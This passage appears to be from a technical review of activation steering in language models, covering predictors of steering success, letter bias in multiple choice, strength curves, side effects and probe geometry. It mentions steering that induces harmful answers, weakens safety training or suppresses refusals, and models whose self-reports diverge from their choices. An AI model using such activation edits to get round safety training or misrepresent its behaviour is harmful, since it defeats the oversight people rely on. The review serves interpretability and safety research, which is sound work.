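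$$d' = \frac{|\mu_+ - \mu_-|}{\sqrt{(\sigma_+^2 + \sigma_-^2)/2}}$$

$\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$ are the average projections of the two groups, and $\sigma_+$ and $\sigma_-$ are their standard deviations. Across the 36 datasets, steering tended to have larger effects and move fewer prompts in the wrong direction when agreement or $d'$ was higher. In the later thesis, Braun concludes that steering is unreliable when a behaviour's representation is too complicated for a single direction to approximate.

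Bas and Novak report the opposite. Across their 50 behaviours, the correlation between separation and steering success was −0.045, which is practically zero.

The conflict is probably smaller than it looks, because the two studies measured different things. Bas and Novak describe their measure in one place as a difference between average activations and in another as a difference between the trait scores of the training texts. Neither version accounts for the spread within each group. Suppose two behaviours have the same gap of 2 between their groups' average projections. If the standard deviation within each group is 0.5 for the first behaviour, $d'$ is 4 and the groups hardly overlap. If it is 2 for the second, $d'$ is 1 and the groups overlap heavily.

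The two studies also measured outcomes differently. Braun and colleagues measured how much steering changed the score of one answer letter. Bas and Novak used the average trait score of steered free text without subtracting the score of unsteered text, so a trait that the model shows anyway would count as a success even if the vector did nothing.

*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) shows that mixing very different behaviours can also hide a real relationship. Billa's predictor uses the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to an activation from an earlier layer and reads off the most probable token. The predictor is the share of prompts for which that token is the right answer. Across 24 sets of prompts with matching formats and two possible answers each, its correlation with the steering effect was between 0.86 and 0.91 in five models. Across sets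 with different formats and numbers of answers, it was only 0.18 and not statistically significant. The behaviours Bas and Novak tested, which include pirates, punctuation rules and personality traits, are surely at least as hard to compare, and each had its own scoring rubric.

There is a simple reason why the logit lens should predict success when the target is a single word. Call the output step $C$. If it is roughly linear, then

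$$C(h + v) \approx C(h) + C(v)$$

and the steering vector $v$ raises the target word's score only if $C(v)$ gives that word a high score. On Gemma-2-2B, Billa steered prompts about London towards Paris. At layer 22, where the lens could already read some of the answers, the model completed "Big Ben is located in" with "the heart of Paris, France". At layer 13, the middle layer that many experimenters would choose by default, steering had no effect.

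This approach is hard to extend to sycophancy or hallucination, which have no single target word. Its accuracy also depends partly on the easy cases, where the lens detects nothing and steering has no effect. Without them, the correlation falls to about 0.5 on two of the smaller models but stays above 0.8 on the larger ones.

Hundia and colleagues tested $d'$ itself on free text, but to choose layers rather than to rank behaviours. They steered at the three layers with the highest $d'$ and kept the best one. In multiple choice, this recovered a median of 97% of the gain from searching all 22 layers. In free text, it recovered 90% to 100%, depending on how they built the vectors. In both settings, it took 15 test runs instead of 110.

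The multiple-choice results also fit the original claim about behaviours. For three of the five behaviours, the maximum $d'$ was high, between about 5 and 10, and steering at the best layer raised the share of answers showing the behaviour by an average of 48 percentage points. For the other two, survival instinct and sycophancy, the maximum $d'$ was about 2, and the average rise was 20 points.

Predicting individual successes was harder. Hundia and colleagues checked whether each steered output's activation fell on the positive or negative side of the midpoint between the two training groups. In multiple choice, this check identified successes almost perfectly for the three well-separated behaviours, but barely better than chance for the other two. In free text, the results were inconsistent for every type of vector.

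Another option is to start steering and stop early if it isn't working. Fan and colleagues trained a classifier to predict whether a finished answer would be too weakly steered, successfully steered or too strongly steered. Its input was how steering changed the model's activations over the first six tokens of the answer. On concepts absent from its training data, it scored about 0.7 on macro-F1, a measure of accuracy that gives each outcome equal weight and is 1 for a perfect classifier. The direction in which the activations moved was more informative than how far they moved. When the researchers used the classifier to choose steering strengths, they found a working strength about 98% as often as an exhaustive search did, while generating about 11% as many tokens.

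Predicting how well a vector steers may require a different measure when the vector comes from a sparse autoencoder. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) reports that a feature tends to steer worse when other features point in similar directions, but the correlations are weak, about −0.14 to −0.29 across all features.

For a new behaviour, $d'$ is a good way to choose which layer to steer and a reasonable first check on multiple-choice questions. None of these studies tests it across dozens of behaviours in free text, which would be needed to settle the disagreement with Bas and Novak.

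### Multiple choice and free text

Steering can raise a multiple-choice score by pushing the model towards an answer letter rather than the behaviour it stands for. Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *What Does Activation Steering Control?* by building a vector and then relabelling the answers. They used NormBank, a dataset that classifies behaviour in particular settings as taboo, normal or expected. During training, A always meant taboo, B normal and C expected. In one test, A meant expected, B taboo and C normal. With these labels, a vector for expected behaviour should favour A if it pushes towards the idea, but C if it pushes towards the letter.

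Steering mostly shifted the model towards the letter that originally labelled the target, rather than towards the target's meaning. With the original labels, steering increased the model's preference for the target by 4.63 on a log-probability scale, after subtracting the effect of random vectors. Under the five other labellings, the shift towards the original letter was still between 3.00 and 4.13. The shift towards the intended meaning ranged from 2.18 down to −0.97, where a negative value means the model moved away from it.

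Gao and colleagues identified the directions that most directly affect the model's choice between letters. The component along those directions made up 15% of the vector's squared length but produced 96% of the letter effect. The letter effect almost disappeared when they instead recorded the training activations at the end of the scenario, before the model had seen any answer options.

This doesn't discredit all the multiple-choice results above. Gao and colleagues kept the letters fixed during training, whereas Tan and colleagues shuffled them. The letter effect dominated about three quarters of the way through the model but not at the halfway point, and most of the older experiments on Llama 2 steered at layer 13 of 32. The effect also depended on the task, since vectors for a dataset of moral judgements followed the meaning and not the letter. But these results do give a mechanism for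 the biases towards A or B that Tan and colleagues observed, which shuffling evidently didn't remove completely.

A behaviour can appear steerable in one question format but not in another. Gao and colleagues applied the published contrastive vectors for hallucination, refusal and sycophancy to two Llama 2 models, on both multiple-choice questions and open prompts. Three judge models scored 918 written answers, and their scores agreed closely with human scores on a sample of 180.

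| Behaviour | Multiple choice | Free text |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | increased | increased |
| Refusal | large increase | no clear change |
| Sycophancy | no increase | increased |

In experiments by Hundia and colleagues, sycophancy also appeared easier to steer in free text than in multiple choice. In multiple choice, steering raised the share of sycophantic answers by 24, 2 and 12 percentage points in the three models. In free text, using vectors averaged over written answers, it raised the judge's score by about half the scale in all three. The two scales aren't directly comparable, and one model already chose the sycophantic option 86% of the time, which left little room for an increase. Still, a researcher who used only multiple choice would probably have classed sycophancy as hard to steer.

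The error is in the opposite direction for refusal. A safety team that relied on the multiple-choice score would think it had made the model refuse more often, when the model's written answers had hardly changed.

### Describing risk and taking it

Written answers can also mislead if they only describe what the model would do. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, steered four open-weight models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and compared what the models reported about risk with the choices they made. The self-reports came from two questionnaires designed for people, a general personality inventory and a survey about risky activities. The choices came from two gambling tasks, in which the player decides how many cards to turn over or how far to pump up a balloon that may burst.

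The researchers built vectors in nine ways, which fall into four groups by the source of the training data. The table gives each group's median effect as a multiple of the standard deviation for random vectors. The researchers counted anything above 3.5 as a real effect.

| Source of the vector | Effect on choices | Effect on questionnaires |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions of a risk-taking person (three methods) | 0.7 | 6.6 |
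| General personality profiles (two methods) | 0.4 | 8.9 |
| The model's own choices in the task (two methods) | 42.1 | 1.8 |
| Instructions to take risks in the task (two methods) | 6.2 | 6.9 on personality, 33.4 on risky activities |

Steering vectors made from descriptions and personality profiles passed the threshold in 31 of 40 tests on questionnaires and in none of the 40 tests on choices. Steering up to eight times more strongly did not help on the choice tests. A model steered this way gives questionnaire answers that describe a risk-taker, but its choices stay the same.

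Only the vectors from task instructions changed both, and much of their effect on choices came from cues other than risk, mostly cues about quantity. For example, an instruction to flip as many cards as possible encourages large numbers as well as risk. When Kocielnik and colleagues removed the vector components that matched such cues, only 32% of the effect on choices remained, and it no longer passed the threshold at any steering strength.

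The vectors built from the model's own choices kept 74% of their effect after the same removal, so they contain more than a preference for large numbers. But they don't seem to represent risk-taking in general, because only 7% of their effect carried over from one gambling task to the other.

The researchers also combined a vector that moved the model's choices with the reverse of one that moved its questionnaire answers. In 69% to 89% of cases, depending on the model, the steered model reported more risk-taking while choosing more cautiously, or reported less risk-taking while choosing less cautiously.

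These experiments cover only one trait, and the choices were single decisions that the researchers read from the probabilities of the possible answers. They are still a reason for caution about the high scores for personality traits in the study by Bas and Novak, because a judge that reads a steered answer can tell whether the model sounds bold or anxious but not whether it would decide differently.

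### Comparison with prompting and fine-tuning

Prompting is usually the strongest baseline for steering on a single prompt. In the comparison by Bas and Novak, steering scored two or three points higher than prompting on personality traits and misaligned behaviour, but more than 20 points lower on persona archetypes and public figures. Steered answers also averaged 44.0 out of 100 for relevance to the question and 49.3 for coherence, compared with around 80 and 88 for prompted answers. Those averages cover all trials, with steering strengths from 1 to 20, so they may include strengths that nobody would use in practice.

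Steering's clearest apparent advantage over prompting is on hallucination, where Bas and Novak report scores more than 60 points higher. Steering could plausibly produce confident falsehoods more readily than an instruction does, but average coherence was below 50, so some of the difference may be incoherent text that the judge model mistook for hallucination. Hundia and colleagues warn that judge models can make this mistake, and they excluded incoherent settings for that reason.

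It is less clear how steering compares with fine-tuning. Bas and Novak list fine-tuning among their methods but give no scores for it. On Wu and colleagues' AXBENCH, prompting steered best and fine-tuning came second, ahead of the steering vectors available in early 2025. Gradient-trained vectors have since narrowed the gap in some tests, but the newer studies of individual behaviours mostly compare one steering vector with another, so we can't tell from them how much steering has caught up.

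Prompting has some of the same weaknesses. When Kocielnik and colleagues put their descriptions and instructions into prompts instead of vectors, the methods ranked in a similar order. Telling a model that it is a bold, thrill-seeking person is therefore no more reliable for making it gamble than steering it with a vector built from that description.

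## What happens as the push gets stronger?

As the strength of a steering vector rises from zero, the output usually changes little at first, then shows the intended behaviour more and more often, and finally breaks down into repetition or nonsense. The measured behaviour can become less frequent at the highest strengths because the broken text no longer shows it clearly. When Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) steered models towards harmful answers in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, coherent harmful answers became more common over the lower strengths and rarer over the higher ones, where the output degenerated.

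To compare such curves across layers and models, we need a common unit, because activations differ greatly in length. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) measures the push as a fraction $r$ of the current activation's own length:

$$h' = h + r \lVert h \rVert \hat{v}$$

Here $\hat{v}$ is the steering vector scaled to length 1. The experiments there vary $r$ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1.

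*A Geometric Account of Activation Steering* stresses that adding a vector changes both the angle and the length of the activation. If $h$ starts at right angles to $v$, the push turns it towards $v$ by $\arctan r$ and multiplies its length by $\sqrt{1 + r^2}$. At $r = 0.5$, the activation turns by 27° and becomes 12% longer. At $r = 1$, it turns by 45° and becomes 41% longer. At $r = 10$, it turns by 84° and becomes about ten times as long. The rotation can never exceed 90°, so beyond a certain point a stronger push mostly adds length.

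### Steering and evidence in the prompt add up

Bigelow and colleagues worked out a formula for the rising part of the curve. They asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct whether it would make statements from five sets, each of which fit a persona such as a narcissist or a moral nihilist. They varied the steering strength and the number of example answers in the prompt, using up to 128 answers that all fit the persona. Enough examples will make a model adopt a persona without steering.

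If $p$ is the probability of an answer that fits the persona, their formula for its log-odds is

$$\log \frac{p}{1-p} = b + a\alpha + \gamma N^{1-\delta}$$

where $\alpha$ is the steering strength and $N$ is the number of examples. The constant $b$ is the model's starting point, $a$ is the effect of one unit of strength, and $\gamma$ and $\delta$ determine how fast the examples accumulate. Each further example counts for less than the one before.

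The steering term follows from the linear representation hypothesis. If a linear readout $w$ gives the log-odds, steering with strength $\alpha$ along direction $v$ adds $\alpha\, (w \cdot v)$ to them, whatever the prompt. Bigelow and colleagues interpret steering as changing the persona's prior probability, and the examples as evidence for the persona.

Adding a constant to the log-odds can have very different effects on the probability. Take $b = -6$, $a = 2$, $\gamma = 1$ and $\delta = 0.5$, which are made-up values:

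| Examples in the prompt | Strength 0 | Strength 1 | Strength 2 | Strength 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2% | 2% | 12% | 50% |
| 16 | 12% | 50% | 88% | 98% |
| 36 | 50% | 88% | 98% | 99.8% |

A vector at strength 1 adds 2 to the persona's log-odds with either no examples or 16. With no examples, it appears to have little effect, but with 16 it raises the persona's probability from 12% to 50%. This explains why the curve starts flat, and it is a reason to doubt that a strength chosen on short chat prompts will suit an agent with a long context.

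Setting the log-odds to zero gives the number of examples at which the persona becomes more likely than not:

$$N^* = \left( -\frac{b + a\alpha}{\gamma} \right)^{1/(1-\delta)}$$

In the made-up case, the crossover point falls from 36 examples without steering to 16 at strength 1 and 4 at strength 2. The formula's predicted crossover points correlated with the real ones at 0.97. When Bigelow and colleagues fitted the formula on some steering strengths and tested it on others, its predictions correlated with the model's actual probabilities at 0.98.

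The formula fits very well over a limited range of strengths, from −3 to 3 for three of the personas and from −1.5 to 1.5 for the other two. Steering usually worked at only one or a few layers, and it had no clear effect in one small model, phi-4-mini-instruct. The formula was fitted to averages over many prompts, so it is compatible with the earlier finding that steering shifts behaviour the wrong way on many individual prompts.

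### How a push changes the choice of words

*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) analyses how steering affects individual words, including at strengths where the log-odds formula no longer applies. It uses a simplified model that has learned its training data perfectly and whose final step is linear. In this model, a concept is a set of words, and each context belongs to one concept.

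For each word $z$, let $M(z)$ be its average log-probability in the contexts used as positive examples, minus its average in the negative ones. Under these assumptions, adding a mean-difference vector at strength $\alpha$ changes the probability of each word to

$$p_\alpha(z) \propto p(z)\, e^{\alpha M(z)}$$

Here is a made-up example with a vector for joy and only three possible next words:

| Word | $M$ | Strength 0 | Strength 1 | Strength 2 | Strength 3 |
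|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0 | 90% | 43% | 3% | 0.1% |
| happy | 2 | 9% | 32% | 14% | 2% |
| ecstatic | 4 | 1% | 26% | 84% | 98% |

The combined probability of the two joyful words rises along an S-shaped curve from 10% to almost 100%. But the probability of "happy" rises and then falls, because a word gains probability only while its $M$ is above the current average, and that average keeps rising as the push shifts probability towards words with a high $M$. Every word's probability therefore peaks exactly once, except for words with the highest or lowest $M$. At strength 3 the model in the example writes "ecstatic" almost every time, so a judge would find the text very joyful but mostly incoherent.

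Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that, as steering strength increases, words outside the target concept reach their peak probability before words inside it. This leaves a useful range of strengths in which the concept is already prominent and several words are still plausible. The peaks vary with context, so no single strength is ideal for every prompt.

They also calculate the cost of a small push. Cross-entropy, the standard measure of how badly a model predicts text, rises by approximately

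$$\tfrac{1}{2}\, \alpha^2\, \overline{\mathrm{Var}(M)}$$

where the bar denotes an average over contexts. There is no term proportional to $\alpha$, so a very small push costs almost nothing, and doubling a small push roughly quadruples its cost.

Steering can improve a model's performance on a particular task. Astra's edit to Qwen, for example, raised the model's mathematics score by removing a fault. Taimeskhanov and colleagues conclude that steering necessarily degrades global performance. This is true of text prediction for a model that already predicts ordinary text as well as possible, since any change makes its predictions worse, but it doesn't imply that performance must fall on every task.

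The predictions held up well on eleven real models, the largest with several billion parameters. When the researchers steered towards concepts such as joy, evil and sycophancy, the probabilities of individual words rose and fell as expected. Errors on a million tokens of web text increased as the steering strength moved away from zero in either direction. A judge model's estimates of how often the concept appeared mostly followed an S-shaped curve as strength increased. In the exceptions, punctuation marks sometimes became the most probable tokens, and the text degenerated before the concept became dominant.

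### Layer normalisation and very strong pushes

Real transformers contain a step that the simplified model leaves out. Before each block of a layer reads the residual stream, layer normalisation rescales the activation to a standard size. In its simplest form, for an activation with $d$ numbers, it is

$$\mathrm{LN}(x) = \sqrt{d}\, \frac{x}{\lVert x \rVert}$$

A block therefore reads the direction of the activation but not its length. When the push is very strong, $h + \alpha v$ points almost exactly along $v$, whatever $h$ was. The later blocks all receive inputs of standard size, so what they can add to the stream is limited, while $\alpha v$ keeps growing. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that if the experimenter adds the vector at every token, the final scores approach

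$$\mathrm{LN}(v)\, W^\top$$

where $W$ is the matrix that converts the last activation into a score for each token. The activation $h$ has dropped out of the expression, so the model gives the same distribution over next words for every prompt. It has in effect stopped reading the prompt. This also explains why prediction errors level off at high strengths instead of growing forever.

A very strong push leaves the model predicting mainly words associated with the vector. At a strength of 200, the most probable next words included "happiness", "ecstatic" and "laughter" for joy, and "brilliant", "superior" and "impeccable" for sycophancy. Looking at these words is a quick way to check what a vector contains, but a vector can pass this check and still steer badly at usable strengths.

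Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest choosing a strength in two steps. An experimenter first finds the highest strength at which the output still depends on the prompt and the model's probability is not concentrated on a few words. Within that range, they pick the strength at which the concept appears most in the output while the rise in prediction errors stays under a chosen limit.

### A small part of the vector can do much of the damage

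Text often deteriorates well before a push is strong enough to override the prompt. In *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026) trace much of this deterioration to a small component of the steering vector. They built mean-difference vectors for four behaviours in three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and measured how sensitive each behaviour was to small changes in the vector.

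Their loss is $L = -\log p(y)$, where $y$ is a first word that signals the desired behaviour, such as the "I" that begins a refusal. They then estimate the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the steering vector:

$$H = \nabla_v^2 L$$

Each eigenvector of $H$ is a direction, and its eigenvalue $\lambda$ measures how sharply the loss curves along it. A step of length $s$ along that direction changes the loss by $\tfrac{1}{2}\lambda s^2$ in addition to any linear effect. The researchers call the directions with the largest eigenvalues sharp. In the 36 combinations of model, behaviour and layer they tested, the curvature along the sharpest direction was 50 to 3,727 times the curvature along the flattest.

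The 15 sharpest directions typically contained 1% to 5% of the steering vector's squared length. They would contain only about 0.4% of a random vector's squared length, because activations in these models are about 4,000 numbers long. Even a small component can have a large effect on the loss where the curvature is high. If 2% of the squared length lies along directions with 1,000 times the curvature of the rest, that 2% contributes about 20 times as much to the second-order change in the loss as the other 98%.

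The remedy is to subtract the component along the sharp directions $e_1, \dots, e_{15}$:

$$v_{\text{clean}} = v - \sum_{i=1}^{15} (v \cdot e_i)\, e_i$$

This method ablates the sharp directions from the steering vector instead of from the activation. The cleaned vector is less than 3% shorter than the original and points in nearly the same direction (cosine similarity above 0.974). Finding the sharp directions takes 12 prompts and less than two minutes per layer on one graphics card.

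Azizi and colleagues compared the two vectors on written answers in 25 combinations of model, layer and behaviour, covering positive sentiment, sycophancy and refusal. The cleaned vector did better in all 25. At one layer of Mistral-7B, the score for positive sentiment rose from 0.67 to 0.97. The largest differences were in refusal, where the vectors were supposed to make the models refuse more harmful requests:

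| Model | Unsteered | Original vector | Cleaned vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 78% | 36–44% | 88–98% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62% | 24–52% | 74–76% |

The ranges cover different layers. Cleaning the vector reduced the change in Llama's next-word probabilities by a factor of three to four, but it appears to do more than weaken the push. Weakening the original vector should at best bring refusals back to the unsteered rate, whereas the cleaned vector raised them above it in most cases. The cleaned vector also beat the reversed original by 23 to 38 percentage points in the four refusal conditions where the original had the wrong effect.

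The original sycophancy vectors were meant to make answers more honest but made them less honest, and cleaning only reduced the harm. The best number of directions to remove also depends on the behaviour. For refusal in Qwen, removing just one direction raised the rate from 44% to 90%. For sycophancy in Llama, removing five worked best and removing 25 did worse.

The claim that the sharp directions are adversarial has weaker support. Steering along them alone favoured the wrong answer on 53% to 100% of prompts, depending on the condition. But random directions did so on 60% to 86% in most conditions, and about half of the figures for sharp directions are no higher than that. Azizi and colleagues' other description, that sharp directions are noise, fits better. When they reversed the vectors to make models refuse less, the sharp part alone had little useful effect, and the cleaned vector worked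 better than the original.

### One direction, four tasks

So far, a stronger push has meant more of the same behaviour until the text breaks down. Hewitt shows that this need not be so. Using gradient descent, Hewitt trained a single direction $v$ together with four strengths, so that each of the vectors

$$\alpha_1 v, \quad \alpha_2 v, \quad \alpha_3 v, \quad \alpha_4 v$$

steers a language model towards a different task and not towards the other three. One task is to write with negative sentiment, for instance when the prompt asks for a few sentences about a weekly trip to the corner shop. Turning up the strength of this vector changes which behaviour appears.

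In the other experiment, Hewitt trained two vectors that each steer well for their own task. Their sum steers for a third, unrelated task, so someone who tested the vectors separately and then applied them together would get neither of the original behaviours.

Hewitt takes the results as evidence of highly non-linear processing inside the model. This may well be right, but competition between words can produce similar effects even when every step before the final probabilities is linear. In the joy example, "ecstatic" overtakes "happy" as the strength rises. Sums can surprise us in the same way. Suppose that two vectors change the scores of three equally likely words as follows:

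| Word | Vector 1 | Vector 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +8 | −8 | 0 |
| B | −8 | +8 | 0 |
| C | +5 | +5 | +10 |

Vector 1 makes the model choose A about 95% of the time, and vector 2 does the same for B. When both are applied, the model almost always chooses C. This could still fit the linear representation hypothesis if each vector contained some of C, hidden behind a stronger effect. Hewitt's tasks concern whole responses, which are harder to explain as a competition between a few words. Either way, we can't predict from tests of a vector alone, or at one strength, what it will do in combination or at another strength.

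The objection that trained vectors are artificial is especially strong here, because Hewitt used gradient descent to find a direction with these odd properties. Hewitt doubts that averages are any more natural and points out that trained vectors steer better. Hewitt also replies that anyone who relies on the distinction should define naturalness precisely and show that the definition excludes these counterexamples. Hewitt accepts that such a definition may exist and that some directions may be linear.

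Shukla's *Behavior Is Not Representation* gives some support to the doubt about averages. It tested whether steering vectors contain the concepts they steer towards, using a sparse autoencoder to break down vectors for 950 concepts in Gemma-2-2B-it across four steering methods and five layers. The matching concept was among the 20 strongest components at most 0.4% of the time, no more than chance would predict. Part of this failure could come from the autoencoder, since its dictionary may lack the right direction.

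The argument from performance is less persuasive, because a vector can steer well without matching a concept in the model. An experiment designed to find exceptions also can't measure how common they are. The effects of ordinary mean-difference vectors have changed fairly smoothly over moderate strengths, both in the persona experiments and in the tests on eleven models. Hewitt's advice not to rely on linearity still seems right for safety work, where a rare exception could be harmful, but it would be a mistake to conclude that most steering vectors switch tasks as they get stronger.

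### Side effects on other behaviours

A vector can change behaviours other than its target even at strengths where the text is still fluent. Braun and colleagues warned in 2024 that steering often lowers a model's general performance and that many papers don't measure the drop or underestimate it. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) measured side effects across 67 behaviours in Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B.

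The researchers kept only the mean-difference vectors that reliably changed their target behaviour, about 50 per model. For each vector, they found the range of strengths that kept the text coherent and tested five strengths within it on 96 prompts, ranging from coding problems to angry customer complaints. A judge model scored every answer from 1 to 4 on all 67 behaviours, and the researchers fitted a line to show how each behaviour's score changed with strength.

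Between 33% and 50% of the pairs showed a significant side effect, or roughly 22 to 33 side effects for each steered behaviour. The typical significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points across the whole range of strengths. Random directions changed scores by only about 0.007 points, so the side effects aren't simply what any disturbance would produce. Some vectors had far fewer side effects than others. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards initiative changed 36 other behaviours, while steering towards detecting harmful intent changed nine.

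About 64% of the variation in side effects lies along a single axis from elaborate to terse answers. A vector that makes a model take more initiative also tends to make it explain more and write less concisely. Response length explains at most 19% of the measured effects, so longer answers alone don't account for this pattern.

Experimenters often check for side effects by measuring the cosine similarity between two steering vectors. Ong and colleagues found that this similarity explains at most 19% of the variation in side effects, and the best of several refinements explains only 23%. One reason is that similarity is symmetric and side effects are not. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness makes the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty makes it less thorough. Among pairs with significant effects both ways, 18% to 26% have effects with opposite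 signs. A symmetric measure can't predict both effects correctly in these pairs because it gives the same value in both directions.

The researchers got better predictions by using unsteered text to estimate how a push changes as it passes through later layers, then using linear probes to estimate its likely effect on each behaviour. When the method predicted a large side effect, it was right about whether the behaviour would increase or decrease in 68% to 78% of cases. The predictions are accurate enough to decide what to test first, but not to replace testing.

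Steering can also weaken a model's safety training, even when the vector comes from a narrow and apparently unrelated task.

### Could a prompt produce the same activations?

*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that when steering makes a model misbehave, almost surely no prompt could have put the model in the same internal state.

Prompts consist of discrete tokens, so one could list them all, and each produces one particular set of activations. These are isolated points in a continuous space. Adding a random vector to an activation therefore has zero chance of landing exactly on an activation that another prompt produces, just as adding a random real number to a whole number has zero chance of giving another whole number.

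Real steering vectors aren't random, because experimenters compute them from the model's own activations. To deal with this, Mishra and colleagues consider the squared distance between a steered activation on prompt $s$ and a natural activation on another prompt $s'$, as a function of the model's weights $\Theta$:

$$D(\Theta) = \lVert h_s(\Theta) + v(\Theta) - h_{s'}(\Theta) \rVert^2$$

If the model's neurons use smooth functions, $D$ is analytic, meaning it equals its Taylor series around every point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights with probability zero. Mishra and colleagues construct weights for which $D$ isn't zero, so it can't be zero everywhere. An exact match therefore has probability zero for any given pair of prompts, and since there are only countably many pairs, it also has probability zero across all pairs. They use an earlier result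 to extend this from random initial weights to trained models.

The theorem requires at least two prompts in each group used to build the mean difference. With one prompt in each, $v = h(p^+) - h(p^-)$, and adding $v$ to the activation on $p^-$ gives exactly the activation on $p^+$. But even if someone chooses a vector that makes the steered activation match a prompt's activation at one token, the two almost surely differ at the next.

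The theorem is only about exact equality. It would also hold for adding a random vector a billionth as long as the activation, which would leave the output unchanged. So it doesn't show that steered activations are far from natural ones, or that they are unusual in any way that affects the model's output. Mishra and colleagues leave near-matches to future work, and the proof also doesn't cover rounding in actual computers.

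Different internal states can lead to the same words, so a prompt may produce the same behaviour as steering even if the activations differ. Bigelow and colleagues found that examples in a prompt and a steering vector can shift a model's answers by the same amount. Mishra and colleagues object to treating the two as equivalent because the activations differ. The two findings are compatible, since the log-odds formula describes only the answers.

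In safety testing, harmful answers from a steered model are evidence of a risk wherever an attacker can edit activations, as with open-weight models. Testers have to check separately whether a user who can only type prompts could get the same answers, because steering results don't show this.

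## Why can a direction predict a behaviour without controlling it?

A probe can be very accurate and still point in a direction that is useless for steering. Its accuracy depends on how activations vary across a dataset, and training it never involves the model's later layers. The effect of steering, however, depends on what those layers do with the changed activation.

Let $b$ be a number that measures the behaviour, such as the log-odds that the model refuses a request. For a small push,

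$$b(h + \alpha v) - b(h) \approx \alpha\, v \cdot \nabla b(h)$$

The gradient $\nabla b(h)$ gives how fast $b$ rises as each number in the activation $h$ increases. To first order, the push changes $b$ by its strength times the dot product of the steering vector and the gradient. If the two are at right angles, a small push has almost no effect, however well the direction predicts the behaviour. The gradient also depends on $h$, so it can differ from prompt to prompt. At higher strengths, the curvature that Azizi and colleagues measured matters too.

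### A worked example

Suppose that an activation consists of two numbers, $x$ and $y$. Texts with some trait have an average activation of $(1, 0)$ and texts without it have an average of $(-1, 0)$, so the means differ by $(2, 0)$. Within each group, the covariance matrix is

$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.8 \\ 0.8 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Both numbers have variance 1, and they tend to rise and fall together. Only $x$ differs between the groups on average.

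A classifier that uses the mean difference looks at $x$ alone. Each group's average is one standard deviation from the midpoint, so it is right about 84% of the time. A better classifier also uses $y$, because $y$ reveals some of the noise in $x$. When $y$ is high, $x$ is probably high for reasons that have nothing to do with the trait, and the classifier should correct for that. The formula for the ideal probe gives

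$$\Sigma^{-1} \begin{pmatrix} 2 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} \propto \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -0.8 \end{pmatrix}$$

The score $x - 0.8y$ still differs by 2 between the groups, but its standard deviation within each group is 0.6 instead of 1. This classifier is right about 95% of the time.

Now suppose that the model's behaviour is $b = 0.8x + y$, so the gradient is $(0.8, 1)$ everywhere. The effects of the two pushes at strength 1 are

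$$(1, -0.8) \cdot (0.8, 1) = 0, \qquad (2, 0) \cdot (0.8, 1) = 1.6$$

A push along the classifier direction raises $x$ and lowers $y$, and the two changes cancel exactly, so the behaviour does not change. A push along the mean difference does change it. The classifier's score still predicts the behaviour. If the groups are the same size, the score and $b$ have a correlation of 0.49 across all the texts, because texts with the trait tend to have both a higher score and a higher $b$.

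The mean difference is not guaranteed to steer well either. If the behaviour were $b = y$, pushing along the mean difference would do nothing. If it were $b = x - 0.8y$, the classifier would be the better steering vector: a push of length 1 along it would raise $b$ by 1.28, compared with 1 for the mean difference. Which vector steers better depends on the gradient, which neither method uses. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) reports one case in which the direction that separated the classes best steered poorly, while an average of several probes steered well.

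### Filters and patterns

Brain researchers faced this problem before today's language models existed. In *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) imagine two recording channels. One picks up a brain signal plus the patient's heartbeat, and the other picks up only the heartbeat. The best way to extract the signal is to subtract the second channel from the first, which gives both channels equally large weights even though the second contains none of the signal. A surgeon who used large weights to locate a brain function could therefore cut in the wrong place.

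Haufe and colleagues call the vector that extracts a signal a filter, and the vector that describes how the signal shows up in the data a pattern. A probe is a filter. For a single filter $w$, the corresponding pattern is

$$a = \frac{\Sigma_x w}{\mathrm{Var}(w \cdot x)}$$

where $\Sigma_x$ is the covariance matrix of all the data, with both groups together. In the worked example,

$$\Sigma_x w = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0.8 \\ 0.8 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -0.8 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1.36 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

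and the variance of the score is 1.36, so the pattern is $(1, 0)$. The conversion has turned the classifier back into the mean-difference direction, as it always does for the ideal linear classifier of two groups with equal covariance. A pattern is usually a more sensible first guess for steering than a filter, because it omits the terms that are only there to cancel noise. It is still a description of the data, and the later layers may respond to something else.

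At the last layer of a language model, we know how the output depends on the activation. The model stores an output vector $\gamma(z)$ for every word $z$, and the probability of $z$ is proportional to $e^{h \cdot \gamma(z)}$, where $h$ is the final activation. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) uses this to separate measuring a concept from intervening on it. To measure whether the next word will be female or male, we subtract the output vector for "king" from the one for "queen" and average the result with the differences for similar pairs, which gives a vector $\bar\gamma$. The dot product $h \cdot \bar\gamma$ tracks the log-odds of "queen" against "king".

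An intervention has to do more than that. It should raise the log-odds of "queen" against "king" without also changing, say, French against English. The vector $\bar\gamma$ will usually change both, because the measuring vectors for unrelated concepts aren't generally at right angles. Under some assumptions, including that unrelated concepts are uncorrelated across the vocabulary, Park and colleagues derive a vector that changes only the target:

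$$\bar\lambda = \mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1}\, \bar\gamma$$

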